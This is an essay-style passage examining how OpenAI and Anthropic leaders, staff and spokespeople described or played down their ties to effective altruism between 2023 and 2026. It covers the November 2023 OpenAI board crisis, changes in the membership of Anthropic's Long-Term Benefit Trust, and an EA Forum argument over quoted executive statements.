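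### Ties that nobody denied

The table sorts the year's statements by the kind of denial each one makes.

| When | Who | What they said | Kind of denial |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2023 | Altman | Traditional AI safety thinkers picture the danger wrongly | Belief at most, and not about EA by name |
| Spring 2023 | Daniela Amodei, to Vox | Investors who want only returns may not suit Anthropic | None |
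| April 2023 | Altman, to Weiss | Yudkowsky is too far from the technology, but "doomers" are useful | Belief at most, and not about EA by name |
| July 2023 | Dario and Daniela Amodei, to Roose | They reject the label and sympathise with some of the ideas | Identity |
| July 2023 | Anthropic, as Vox described it | It does not identify as an EA company | Identity, applied to the company |
| July 2023 | Anthropic and many staff, as Roose described them | They have distanced themselves from the movement | Probably community |

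The last two rows are reporters' descriptions, without quotations from the company. None of the statements denies that Anthropic had links to EA organisations or that EA had helped to shape it. Either denial would have been hard to defend in 2023, when Muehlhauser held one of the four seats on Anthropic's board. He represented the shareholders from its first funding round, who included Moskovitz.

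That autumn Anthropic created another institutional tie when it announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who would eventually elect three of the company's five directors. The trustees would have no equity in Anthropic, so that they would not profit from a higher share price. According to Brian Israel, Anthropic's general counsel, the board chose the first five trustees together with "some observers, a cross-section of Anthropic stakeholders".

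At least three of the five had a documented tie to EA. Zach Robinson was interim chief executive of Effective Ventures, a foundation that supports EA causes. Neil Buddy Shah had been managing director of GiveWell, and Paul Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. The other two were Jason Matheny, who led the RAND Corporation, and Kanika Bahl, who ran the global development group Evidence Action. Vox found the names impressive but thought the list drew disproportionately on "one particular social movement".

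Anthropic may simply have wanted people who took catastrophic risk seriously and had experience running organisations, and in 2023 a search for such people would have found many effective altruists. But Robinson was running an EA foundation when he was chosen, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic trying to cut its links to the movement. Anthropic's executives also could not easily reverse the choice later, because the trustees would pick their own successors and the executives would have no veto.

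## OpenAI and the label during the board crisis of November 2023

In the autumn of 2023, when Anthropic chose several trustees with EA ties, OpenAI's leaders and employees increasingly feared that the press would paint them as "a bunch of effective altruists", as one of them put it, according to the Wall Street Journal. They discussed this fear in a Slack channel on 15 November, two days before the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence", which the Journal took to mean distancing OpenAI further from EA. The newspaper linked the fear to Bankman-Fried, whom a jury had convicted of fraud earlier that month.

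These messages are more revealing than the public denials of 2023 because their writers were addressing colleagues and had no outside audience to reassure. At least one senior executive saw the EA connection as a problem and wanted to do something about it. It is less clear what the executive wanted to do, because the Journal quoted only a few words and "independence" could mean anything from choosing new directors to answering reporters differently.

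### "None of our board members are effective altruists"

OpenAI was already answering reporters' questions about EA that week. The technology site VentureBeat was writing about the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit board, who would decide when the company had built artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had licences only for technology from before that point, so the directors' beliefs could affect when it stopped getting OpenAI's newest systems.

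The article, as it appears in Fanatical Futurist's *OpenAI's board will decide when humanity has reached AGI* (2023), linked all three of OpenAI's outside directors to EA. They were Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, "None of our board members are effective altruists." The spokesperson added that the outside directors did deal with the EA community, but on AI safety topics or "to offer the perspective of someone not closely involved in the group".

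In the opening of this reply, the company denies on the directors' behalf that they are effective altruists. Toner and McCauley may indeed never have called themselves that. The Daily Beast's *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco* (2023), an opinion piece hostile to the board, declared the denial debunked and cited the directors' ties to the movement as proof. Those ties don't disprove the denial, but they do count against the claim that the directors were "not closely involved" in the community, which is much easier to check.

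The Daily Beast reported that McCauley sat on the UK board of the Centre for Effective Altruism with William MacAskill. Helping to govern one of the movement's central organisations made her closely involved with it, whatever she called herself. The spokesperson may still have been thinking of her when describing an outsider's perspective, because charities often want trustees from beyond their own circle.

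Toner's ties to effective altruism were mostly through Open Philanthropy. She worked there while its annual grants grew from about $10 million to over $200 million, and a profile quoted by The Daily Beast describes her role as helping with that growth. She also gave several talks at EA conferences. In 2021 she took over the OpenAI board seat that Holden Karnofsky had held since Open Philanthropy's grant. Her employer, Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was started with nearly $100 million from Open Philanthropy. The Daily Beast guessed that she had directed much of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk, but the job description it relied on refers to the total budget and doesn't mention AI.

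Both women also advised the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research group. Loeber pointed out in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* that its advisory board had six members. One of the other four worked at Open Philanthropy, and another had founded the group, mostly with Open Philanthropy's money.

Less partisan outlets described the two directors in similar terms. Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reported that both had worked in the movement, and Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* said McCauley had "deep ties" to it. Some effective altruists also saw them as part of the movement. *Why doesn't EA denounce OpenAI*, a post on the EA Forum (the movement's main discussion site), counted "at least two committed EAs" on the board before the crisis. These are all other people's descriptions, and while the documents contain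 much about where Toner and McCauley worked and whom they advised, they contain little about what the two believed or called themselves.

OpenAI's reply resembles the one Ruth gave in the invented case. A reader wondering whether EA had a presence on the board would have concluded that it had almost none. The spokesperson could have prevented this by mentioning McCauley's trusteeship and Toner's former job.

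### Toner's paper and Altman's objection

Toner had become a problem for Altman in October, when she and her co-authors published an academic paper that praised Anthropic for holding back Claude until another company had released a similar product. They wrote that the delay avoided "the kind of frantic corner-cutting that the release of ChatGPT appeared to spur".

Altman told Toner that she had harmed OpenAI, according to the Journal. Al-Sibai recounted in *OpenAI's Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman* that the New York Times saw an email about their meeting. Toner told the board that she wished she had phrased the passage better, and that she had been writing for academics and hadn't expected a wider audience. OpenAI executives warned her that everything about the company ends up in the press.

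Altman then tried to get Toner off the board. *Time*'s sources alleged that he falsely told one director that another wanted her out immediately. A person familiar with Altman's side told the *New Yorker* that Altman admitted he had been "ham-fisted" about it but denied trying to manipulate the board.

In these accounts, Altman's complaint was that a director had publicly criticised her own company in favour of a competitor. Many chief executives would have made the same complaint, which has nothing to do with EA. But the Journal also reported that some of the fears about the EA label centred on Toner. Executives therefore had two reasons to want her off the board, and her praise for the AI company with closer ties to EA probably made matters worse.

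One commenter in the EA Forum thread *Sam Altman returning as OpenAI CEO in principle* made the stronger claim that, shortly before Altman's removal, someone told Ilya Sutskever that the explicit goal was to get effective altruists off the board, starting with Toner. Sutskever was OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. The Journal passage describes a discussion about distance from EA in a channel that included him, but it doesn't mention a plan to clear the board. The evidence for the commenter's claim is suggestive at best. If it is right, the effort to shed the label helped to bring on the crisis, which would nearly reverse the popular story that EA caused it.

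### How EA became the explanation

On Friday 17 November the board announced that it had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". It gave no examples, and for days its members declined to give any. People outside the company proposed theories to explain the removal. The Columbia Journalism Review described one about a secret engineering breakthrough, which several sources soon disputed, and another about infighting on the board that centred on Toner.

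EA was an easy explanation because reporters had just written about the directors' links to it and Bankman-Fried's trial had recently ended. Three days after the removal, Roberts (2023) wrote in *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* that it was hard to know how much the movement had contributed, but a safe bet that the affair would make it even less popular. He quoted Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, who wrote that if this was "really some EA, decel, AI safety coup", the board had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insulting name for someone who wants to slow AI down.)

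In the opinion article *OpenAI's Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Vinod Khosla described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor and blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication". He also mocked "fancy titles", citing Toner's job at Georgetown as an example. Khosla knew the company well, but he also had money in it, which the board had just put at risk.

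On 22 November the chief executive of Cohere, another company that builds language models, also criticised the "self righteousness" of effective altruists in a letter to his staff, according to Bloomberg's *AI Startup Cohere's CEO Slams Effective Altruism in Wake of OpenAI Drama* (2023). Cohere had no part in the dispute, but its chief executive evidently thought his employees needed to know where he stood on EA.

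Two days later the Journal published a long article on the subject, *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley* (McMillan and Seetharaman, 2023). Its abstract describes OpenAI as a company "formed on the principles of effective altruism". The record does not support that description, since OpenAI was more than a year old when it took its grant from Open Philanthropy, and its founders were not known as effective altruists. Within about two weeks, the public could read three wrong or misleading claims: that OpenAI had no effective altruists on its board, that EA was the board's religion, and that the company had been founded on EA.

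### Whether EA caused the removal

Nobody seriously disputes that people with EA ties took part in removing Altman. The claims that EA beliefs motivated the directors, or that the movement organised the removal, go much further. The Daily Beast called the removal ideological, but based this on the directors' connections and their views on AI, and did not identify any EA organisation that had planned it.

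The board was small by then, after three directors had left during 2023: Reid Hoffman, an investor and cofounder of LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, an executive at Neuralink; and Will Hurd, a former congressman. The Journal judged that their departures tipped the board towards academics and outsiders who were less loyal to Altman.

| Director | Main role | Part in the removal | Reported link to EA | On the board after the crisis |
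| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown researcher | Voted for it | Former Open Philanthropy employee, conference speaker | No |
| Tasha McCauley | Entrepreneur | Voted for it | Trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Voted for it | "Tied" to EA in the VentureBeat text, without details | Yes |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI's chief scientist | Voted for it, then regretted it | Some stated sympathy with EA principles, according to Fortune | No |
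| Sam Altman | OpenAI's chief executive | Lost his job | The same, according to Fortune | No, but returned in March 2024 |
| Greg Brockman | OpenAI's president | Not one of the four | None given | No |

Four is the smallest majority of a board of six. If the removal needed a majority of all the directors, Toner and McCauley could not have carried it out alone, and D'Angelo and Sutskever could not have done so without them. A board without its two EA-connected members might therefore have kept Altman. But this is equally true of a board without Quora's chief executive, and few people called the removal a Quora coup. (Loeber came closest, arguing that D'Angelo should have resigned because Quora had a chatbot product, Poe, that partly relied on OpenAI and partly competed with it.)

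The best evidence that beliefs about AI risk mattered is the board's choice of Emmett Shear, a cofounder of the video-streaming company Twitch, as interim chief executive on 19 November. That September, Shear had said that he would slow AI development from a ten to a two. He had also written that he would rather see actual Nazis take over the world than flip a coin on the end of all value. The board would probably not have started with him if it had only wanted a competent manager.

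The directors first appointed Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, and turned to Shear two days later, after she and much of the staff had sided with Altman. Shear's views also fit the AI safety community at least as well as they fit EA, and The Daily Beast quoted nothing from him about the movement. He denied the ideological reading almost as soon as he had the job, writing in a post quoted by the newsletter Read Max that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He was repeating what the directors had told him, and "specific" leaves room for a more general unease. Still, it was an odd thing for him to announce if the board had wanted him to slow OpenAI down.

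The directors' own account hardly changed. In a memo signed by all four, they blamed Altman's "behavior and lack of transparency in his interactions with the board". The New York Times saw the memo, and the EA Forum thread *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI* reproduces part of it. In December, Toner told the Journal that the reason was a lack of trust and not AI safety (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). When she stepped down, she had written that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work".

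By then Toner had good reason to play down ideology, because investors were accusing her of following a religion. As nearly all the staff threatened to quit, an OpenAI lawyer told her that the company might collapse and that she would breach her duties if she didn't resign. She answered that even the company's destruction might be consistent with its mission. She was describing OpenAI's legal structure, in which the board's duty was to the mission of safe and widely beneficial AGI, and no director owed investors a profit. Her answer sounded fanatical to Khosla's side and may seem to support the investors' accusation, but a person could fully accept that structure, which Altman had helped to build, without having heard of EA.

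Toner's contrast between trust and safety is also too neat. She said that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company, and safety was one of the main things the board was there to supervise. A director who thinks AI could kill everyone will take a misleading answer from the chief executive more seriously than one who thinks it is ordinary software. Concern about catastrophic risk may well have made these directors less willing to keep a chief executive they distrusted, even if it wasn't the reason they distrusted him.

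Both sides shared that concern, though. Altman and D'Angelo had both signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Fortune (2024) presumably meant this when it called the affair an "EA vs. EA showdown", on the ground that Altman and Sutskever had also paid lip service to EA principles. The phrase stretches EA to cover anyone who worries about AI, and a definition that broad can't explain why the board removed Altman, because it includes both sides.

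Sutskever is the hardest director to fit into the EA explanation of the crisis. He was a cofounder of OpenAI and one of the most respected scientists in the field. At times he had behaved like a spiritual leader at the company, leading staff in chants of "Feel the AGI!" and burning a wooden effigy representing an unaligned AI. Roberts couldn't establish whether he was an effective altruist. On 20 November, Sutskever wrote that he deeply regretted taking part and signed the staff letter calling on the board to resign, which suggests that he had no settled plan to stop OpenAI for humanity's sake.

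Later reporting makes it unlikely that the Slack discussion of 15 November alone turned him against Altman. Some on the forums have argued that it did, because it exposed the real motive for the campaign against Toner, and the dates fit. But *Time* and the *Washington Post* both reported that senior OpenAI leaders had complained to the board that autumn about Altman's behaviour towards staff. According to the *Post*, those complaints were a major factor in the decision, and the directors had already been debating whether they could hold Altman accountable before they heard the complaints. *Time*'s sources denied that the quarrel over Toner's paper had prompted the removal, though they counted it among the incidents that convinced the four.

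Reporting from 2025 and 2026 supports the same account. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from a book by the Journal reporter Keach Hagey, describes directors who came to distrust Altman and then failed to persuade executives and employees that he should go. Its first example is something he told the board about safety arrangements in the winter of 2022, which again shows how hard it is to separate distrust of Altman from concerns about safety. In April 2026 a *New Yorker* investigation described memos that OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Dario Amodei, had compiled about Altman. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes the investigation's description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations" and reports that some directors saw them as proof.

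Much of this account comes from people who were close to the board or had fallen out with Altman, and Amodei now runs a competitor. These sources are more credible on why the directors removed Altman than on whether he deserved it. OpenAI's summary of an outside review by the law firm WilmerHale is a useful check, because by the time it was published in March 2024 the company had taken Altman's side and had little reason to protect the old directors. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents, and the summary attributed the removal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI did not release the full report.

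There is good evidence that the directors lost trust in Altman, but only weak evidence that they were acting for EA. The movement's clearest contribution came before the crisis. Toner joined the board through a seat that began with Open Philanthropy's grant, and she and McCauley came from a community that had taken catastrophic AI risk seriously for years. Jaan Tallinn, the investor who led Anthropic's first round, gave EA a larger role, saying that the crisis had exposed the fragility of "voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". That description doesn't quite fit OpenAI's non-profit form, which predates its EA funding, but it shows that one of the movement's major donors saw the board as motivated by EA.

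### The new board and the ties it ended

Within five days, OpenAI and Altman agreed on his return. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary; and D'Angelo. Toner and McCauley, the last directors with well-documented roles in EA organisations, left the board.

Users of the EA Forum soon argued over whether "EAs are out" was accurate. The person who wrote the phrase removed it from a post's title after learning that Summers liked EA. Someone else replied that it was true only of people who explicitly identified with the community, and that sorting directors this way seemed tribal. Effective altruists could not agree on who counted as one, so the answer OpenAI's spokesperson had given the week before is slightly more excusable.

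The changes fit the executive's wish for more "independence", but they don't show that OpenAI chose its new directors to distance itself from EA. Toner and McCauley would probably have lost their seats even without ties to EA, because they had tried to remove a chief executive who then returned with the support of nearly all the staff. Sutskever, who had no comparable ties, also lost his seat. D'Angelo kept his, although he had voted the same way and VentureBeat had linked him to the movement.

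In March 2024 OpenAI added three more directors and put Altman back on the board. Sue Desmond-Hellmann had run the Gates Foundation, Nicole Seligman had been Sony's general counsel, and Fidji Simo was chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. OpenAI stressed their experience of leading global organisations and dealing with regulators. Members of the EA Forum looked for connections to their movement and found nothing significant beyond some kind words about it from Desmond-Hellmann. One forum member was fairly sure that Open Philanthropy no longer had any claim to a seat, because its 2017 grant didn't bind later boards.

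Toner and McCauley kept criticising the company from outside. In May 2024 they warned in *The Economist* that OpenAI's experiment in self-governance had failed, citing Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). The board replied that it agreed AI needed effective regulation. OpenAI had also just set up a safety and security committee led by directors, so it had not abandoned the subject of AI risk or the idea that a board should oversee it.

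By September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, had appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to that committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Christiano, whom Anthropic had picked as a trustee, led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021. His role as an adviser to Open Philanthropy ended long ago, and he came to the Foundation from a US government agency that tests AI models. In its announcement, the Foundation praised him for taking seriously the possibility that advanced AI could be catastrophic and for challenging prevailing assumptions, but didn't mention effective altruism.

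## Anthropic's statements of 2025 and 2026 compared with the record

Sixteen months after OpenAI's spokesperson said that none of its directors were effective altruists, two people at Anthropic gave Steven Levy similar answers about themselves and their company. Levy's profile, *If Anthropic Succeeds, a Nation of Benevolent AI Geniuses Could Be Born*, came out in *Wired* on 28 March 2025, according to a blogger's notes titled *WIRED coverage of Anthropic's ambitions*. It quoted three short sentences from Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and one from Amanda Askell, the philosopher who works on Claude's character. Eighteen months later, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reused both women's quotations to give Anthropic's side.

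Two days after the profile, a pseudonymous EA Forum user posted *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* (burner2, 2025), which set the quotations beside a long list of the company's ties to the movement. The title borrows the phrase OpenAI's board used when it removed Altman. The post drew 88 comments, some from people who thought the complaint unfair.

Levy did not print his question. He introduced the first quotation with "Ask Daniela about it", shortly after mentioning that many of the company's early investors had links to EA. "It" therefore probably meant Anthropic's connection to the movement, though he may have asked about her own. As in Ruth's case, an honest answer to one of these questions could mislead someone who asked the other.

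### Daniela Amodei's three sentences

She began, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism." This statement disclaims knowledge and fits none of the five kinds of denial. It doesn't settle whether she belonged to the movement, because members need not be experts on it and outsiders can be. Checking the statement requires examining what she had reason to know.

She had reason to know a great deal about effective altruism. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, cofounded GiveWell and led Open Philanthropy. On the Future of Life podcast, she had described her brother Dario as "a very early GiveWell fan". The couple's 2017 wedding page said they were both excited about effective altruism and explained it as "using evidence and reason to figure out how to benefit others". That explanation is about as good as the movement's own one-line definitions.

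One critic on the forum guessed that she would beat him easily in a quiz about EA, and could only see her sentence as a lie. Someone else replied that marrying an expert doesn't make a person one, however clever they are. She said "the expert", which helps her a little, because people often use that phrase to mean that the questioner should ask somebody else. Her spouse was clearly the expert in their household, so the sentence is literally true, but it is misleading. A reader who knew nothing about her would conclude that she had only a vague idea of what EA was, and that is almost certainly false.

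Her second sentence, "I don't identify with that terminology," describes how she sees herself, and she is the best authority on that. The wedding page was more than seven years old by then, and people's views of a movement can change in much less time, especially when its most famous donor has gone to prison. The sentence also agrees with what she and Dario told Kevin Roose in 2023, and even the critic who called her first sentence a lie accepted this one as true. It would mislead only if Levy had asked about the company, because she answered about herself.

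The third sentence, "My impression is that it's a bit of an outdated term," is the hardest to defend. It is a judgement about the movement, not a denial of ties to it, and it makes the question sound out of date. If it means that the term had fallen out of use, it is false. In March 2025 the Centre for Effective Altruism was still running conferences under that name, and its chief executive was one of the three trustees with power to choose directors of Anthropic.

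Still, she called it an impression and hedged it with "a bit". It may have been a fair impression among people who build AI in San Francisco, since by Karen Hao's account the label had gone out of fashion there. Replies to burner2 offered two other guesses at what she meant. A defender suggested that EA had been a very different idea and community more than ten years earlier, when Dario signed his pledge, so the word might no longer describe whatever the siblings once admired. A less friendly commenter suspected that she was claiming status by implying that the early members were the real thing and today's are latecomers. Her sentence is misleading on most readings and the closest of the three to being untrue.

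None of the three sentences is about Anthropic. If Levy asked about the company's ties, she neither denied nor described them.

Immediately after the quotation, Levy told readers that her husband had cofounded one of EA's most prominent philanthropies and had joined Anthropic that January, and that many others at the company were still engaged with EA. *Wired*'s readers could therefore see the correction alongside the quotation, as Roose's readers could in 2023. The people most likely to be misled were those who later saw the quotations without that context.

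Karnofsky's job at Anthropic was a recent and awkward tie to EA. *Fortune* reported in February 2025 that the company had quietly hired him the month before, as a member of its "technical staff", to help work out its safety strategy. A spokesperson confirmed the hire, and Karnofsky had recently added the position to his LinkedIn profile. The silence isn't good evidence that Anthropic wanted to hide a link to EA, because AI companies rarely announce technical hires and a company already run by a brother and sister had an obvious reason not to draw attention to the president's husband. But the hire does affect how Daniela Amodei's remark that the term was a bit outdated reads, because when *Wired* published it, one of the people who had done most to build the movement had been working at her company for about two months.

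### "Not a theme of the organization"

Askell told Levy that she had definitely met effective altruists at Anthropic, but that "it's not a theme of the organization or anything". She was denying that EA had shaped her employer, which is the broadest of the five kinds of denial and the one with the most evidence to weigh. Curi and Caputo quoted only the denial in 2026, which made her sound more categorical than she had been.

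Whether she was right depends on what counts as a theme. She was right if she meant a stated purpose, because Anthropic never presented itself as an EA company and a new engineer would probably not hear anyone describe EA as its purpose.

Most readers would take it more broadly, to mean that EA had little to do with Anthropic. Against that reading, burner2 cited the pledges and shared housing of earlier years, three large EA funders among the first investors, and several things that were still current:

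- Many early and senior employees called themselves effective altruists or had worked for EA organisations. The post gives no count, but an Anthropic employee confirmed in the comments that he or she knew many colleagues who did.
- The first of the company's stated values was to "maximize positive outcomes for humanity in the long run". Plenty of companies talk about the long run, but "maximize" is closer to the way effective altruists talk.
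- Anthropic had hired someone to lead work on "model welfare", the question of whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection. According to burner2, few people outside EA discuss the subject. Philosophers and consciousness researchers do, however, so this is weaker evidence than the staff.
- All three members of the Long-Term Benefit Trust had connections to EA organisations.

A reply in the comments, evidently from burner2, said Askell's words make Anthropic sound like Google, where an employee might occasionally run into an effective altruist in the cafeteria. The comparison is apt because "I definitely have met people here" misleadingly suggests a few scattered individuals, when some of Anthropic's outside trustees, senior staff and early money came from the movement.

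Askell was not obviously trying to hide her own past. One commenter noted that her personal website still prominently displayed her membership of Giving What We Can, and he doubted that she meant to distance herself from EA at all. Her claim about the organisation is true if "theme" means an official identity, but misleading if it means an influence.

Later hiring brought Askell's own area of work closer to Open Philanthropy, EA's main funder. In November 2025, Carlsmith (2025) announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he would soon join Anthropic to help design Claude's character and its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. He had worked full-time at Open Philanthropy since the start of 2019 and came to lead the team that investigated its main assumptions about AI, which he summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." Askell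 made her statement months earlier, so his move doesn't count against it, though it makes the same statement harder to repeat now.

### Who sat on the trust

In March 2025 the Long-Term Benefit Trust was Anthropic's most important formal tie to effective altruism. When Anthropic closed its third main funding round, it created a class of shares, Class T, that only the trust can hold. These shares let the trust elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number of directors it can elect grows as the company passes set dates and funding totals. Two of the original five trustees, Paul Christiano and Jason Matheny, had left by the time burner2 listed the members.

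The three who remained had ties of varying strength to effective altruism. Zach Robinson had a role in Anthropic's governance while he was chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. Neil Buddy Shah, formerly of GiveWell, now ran the Clinton Health Access Initiative and had spoken at several EA Global conferences. Kanika Bahl ran Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had supported for years.

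A commenter objected to counting Bahl because she had worked in global health since before effective altruism existed, and because a charity with Catholic donors isn't necessarily Catholic. He later found that Open Philanthropy seemed to have been the main funder of Evidence Action, the charity she runs, for many years, and conceded that the link was stronger than he had thought. His original point still holds, because a grant to her charity is very weak evidence that Bahl shares the funder's philosophy and no evidence of her views on AI.

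The membership then changed a great deal.

| Trustee | Reported tie to EA | Autumn 2023 | March 2025 | July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah | Former managing director of GiveWell | Yes | Yes | Yes, as chair |
| Zach Robinson | Led Effective Ventures, then the Centre for Effective Altruism | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kanika Bahl | Runs a charity that GiveWell supports | Yes | Yes | No |
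| Paul Christiano | Former technical adviser to Open Philanthropy | Yes | No | No |
| Jason Matheny | None given | Yes | No | No |
| Richard Fontaine | None given | No | No | Yes |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | None given | No | No | Yes |
| Ben Bernanke | None given | No | No | Yes |

Fontaine, a national security specialist, was the first to join. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that Cuéllar, who has worked in law, government, universities and technology, was joining and that Bahl and Robinson were leaving. Daniela Amodei thanked them and said that the trust "would not be where it is today without them". Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, had joined by July. In about sixteen months, the share of trustees with a reported tie to EA fell from three of three to one of four.

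This is the largest change in Anthropic's documented ties during the period, and it fits with the company wanting more distance from the movement. But there are reasons to doubt that this was the purpose. According to Anthropic, existing trustees select new ones in consultation with the company. If the trust followed that rule for Fontaine, people with EA connections chose the first trustee from outside the movement. Anthropic also linked Fontaine's appointment to the growing importance of AI for national security, and said that Bernanke would contribute to its research on how AI is changing the economy. A company growing this fast would want such people whatever it thought about EA.

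Shah credited the EA-connected trustees Bahl and Robinson with helping to appoint Jay Kreps, a software entrepreneur, and Reed Hastings, the cofounder of Netflix, to the board. Neither is known for working in EA organisations. When the pharmaceutical executive Vas Narasimhan joined later, Anthropic said that directors appointed by the trust now made up a majority of the board, which means at least four of its seven members. These choices do not fit well with the idea that effective altruists hoped to use the trust to put their own people in charge. The movement did have an institutional link to Anthropic in March 2025, but it would have been hard to find a decision showing that it controlled the company.

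### The argument on the EA Forum

burner2 did not ask Anthropic to call itself an EA organisation, and thought it perfectly fine for the Amodeis not to identify with the movement. The complaint was that they and Askell had suggested there were no strong ties when there were. They could simply have said, "yes, many people at Anthropic are motivated by EA principles". From the quotations burner2 inferred that the company had made a communications decision to distance itself, probably because of the label's bad associations. People who are evasive about things that anyone can look up, the post argued, are harder to trust about things that nobody can.

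The most useful reply came from the Anthropic employee, who identified as an effective altruist, got a lot of value from the community and claimed no special insight into the founders' views. The employee considered Anthropic "vastly more EA-flavored than almost any other large company", though vastly less so than EA organisations. The employee would not have made the quoted statements, and thought they gave "a pretty misleading picture" in isolation. But the employee also said that journalists search people's statements for the most damning or hypocritical lines, and that almost nobody looks good when they do. For this reason the employee found many of the comments uncharitable, while still wishing that the company were less evasive.

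Although it comes from one anonymous person, this comment is stronger evidence than most of the thread because it goes partly against the commenter's own interest. Someone who works at Anthropic and likes EA has two reasons to play down the quarrel, but the commenter still concedes burner2's main point.

Another commenter thought the quotations were accurate in context. He argued that readers with only those 44 words to go on would correctly conclude that Anthropic was not an EA company. A full account of who at Anthropic had agreed or fallen out with which part of EA over fifteen years, he said, would have needed far more than two paragraphs. He also thought critics were confusing two meanings of EA, a social community that people identify with and a wish to do good for others. He believed the Amodeis had left the community but still had that wish. He added that the pledges and the shared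 house dated back more than ten years and that some early pledgers no longer want anything to do with the movement. One of them, the 46th to sign, said the movement had become too stupid for him years ago.

The argument from age works well for the pledges and the house, but not for the trust or for Karnofsky, who had arrived that January. The argument from brevity is better. Both women may have said much more that Levy cut, including some version of the sentence burner2 wanted. But brevity alone doesn't explain why nearly all the words he kept distance the speakers from EA, since burner2's alternative is only ten words long.

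Several people defended the distance. One distinguished a company that happens to be full of Mormons from one that calls itself a Mormon company. He argued that the public sees an organisation as EA mostly because it claims to be, and that a private company can't honestly make that claim. A charity that finds another charity does more good could close down and hand over its money, but a company with shareholders can't. This is a sound reason for refusing the label, but it doesn't justify vagueness about the ties. He agreed that Amodei should ideally have been clear about her own relationship with EA and then moved on.

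People also disagreed about whether the evasion was good public relations. A critic argued that hardly anyone cares about EA except effective altruists and people looking for a way to attack them, so an evasive answer mostly helps the attackers. He guessed that perhaps 20% of people in tech would recognise the name. Others thought the figure was higher in Silicon Valley's AI companies, where many people blamed EA for the attempt to remove Altman. Rethink Priorities' survey supports the critic on the general public, but he may have underestimated awareness of EA among the people who matter to an AI company. However, Anthropic's evasive answers in 2025 did not keep its EA ties out of a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026.

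Some effective altruists wanted more distance from Anthropic. One objected to Dario Amodei's recent statements about racing China and to the company's work on increasingly capable models, and proposed that EA Global stop welcoming Anthropic and that 80,000 Hours stop listing its jobs. Another saw a conflict of interest in the large amount of Anthropic stock held by people sympathetic to EA (one guess was $5 billion to $30 billion or more, when the company was worth about $61.5 billion). Many in the movement hoped that some of this money would reach their causes, so they might judge Anthropic too leniently and OpenAI too harshly without noticing. Outsiders who knew about the money would have good reason to discount what effective altruists said about AI policy.

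Distance could help both sides, but only if it is real. Anthropic would look less like an instrument of effective altruism, and the movement would look less like a lobby for one company. Playing down the ties in an interview doesn't remove the stock or the hoped-for donations, and it makes the conflict of interest harder for outsiders to see.

Another complaint was about fairness. One user wrote that Anthropic had drawn money and staff from a community that others built, and that fewer people would support the community in future if those who benefited never admitted it. Someone replied that Anthropic had given plenty back through its safety research, and that its early investors had made enormous gains on paper.

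The commenter who raised the conflict of interest was surprised that anyone found Amodei's corporate language surprising. He thought executives of companies this size almost always speak that way when they represent the company. If he is right, burner2's inference about trust is weaker, because when nearly all executives give evasive answers, an evasive answer does little to distinguish the honest ones from the dishonest ones. He was more worried that many on the forum had apparently assumed that sharing EA's values would protect a company's leaders from the influence of money and power. He thought FTX should have taught them otherwise.

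One sceptic pointed out that the post's title alleges a pattern, but the post describes a single article. Someone explained that the title was a joke about OpenAI's board, but the objection is still a good one. In 2023 Daniela Amodei had told a reporter that she was sympathetic to some of EA's ideas. One forthcoming answer and one evasive answer are not a consistent policy of denial, and they make a deliberate "communications decision" a little less likely.

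### The quarrel over a wedding page

The angriest part of the thread was about whether critics should have quoted the wedding page. One person thought that in more normal circles, comparing an executive's wedding page with her corporate statements would seem obsessive and mean. Another said it would be a low blow in any circle he had known, including corporate ones. He said several people he had wanted to hire for leadership jobs in EA had declined because they didn't want strangers on the EA Forum picking over their private lives.

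Others replied that people were criticising her voluntary statement to a journalist, not her private life, and using the page to check that statement. One argued that an executive with great influence over a dangerous technology has a weaker claim than an ordinary employee to keep her views on that technology private, and that a page hundreds of guests could read is not like a private conversation. The same commenter added that this would not justify paparazzi hounding celebrities over matters of no public importance.

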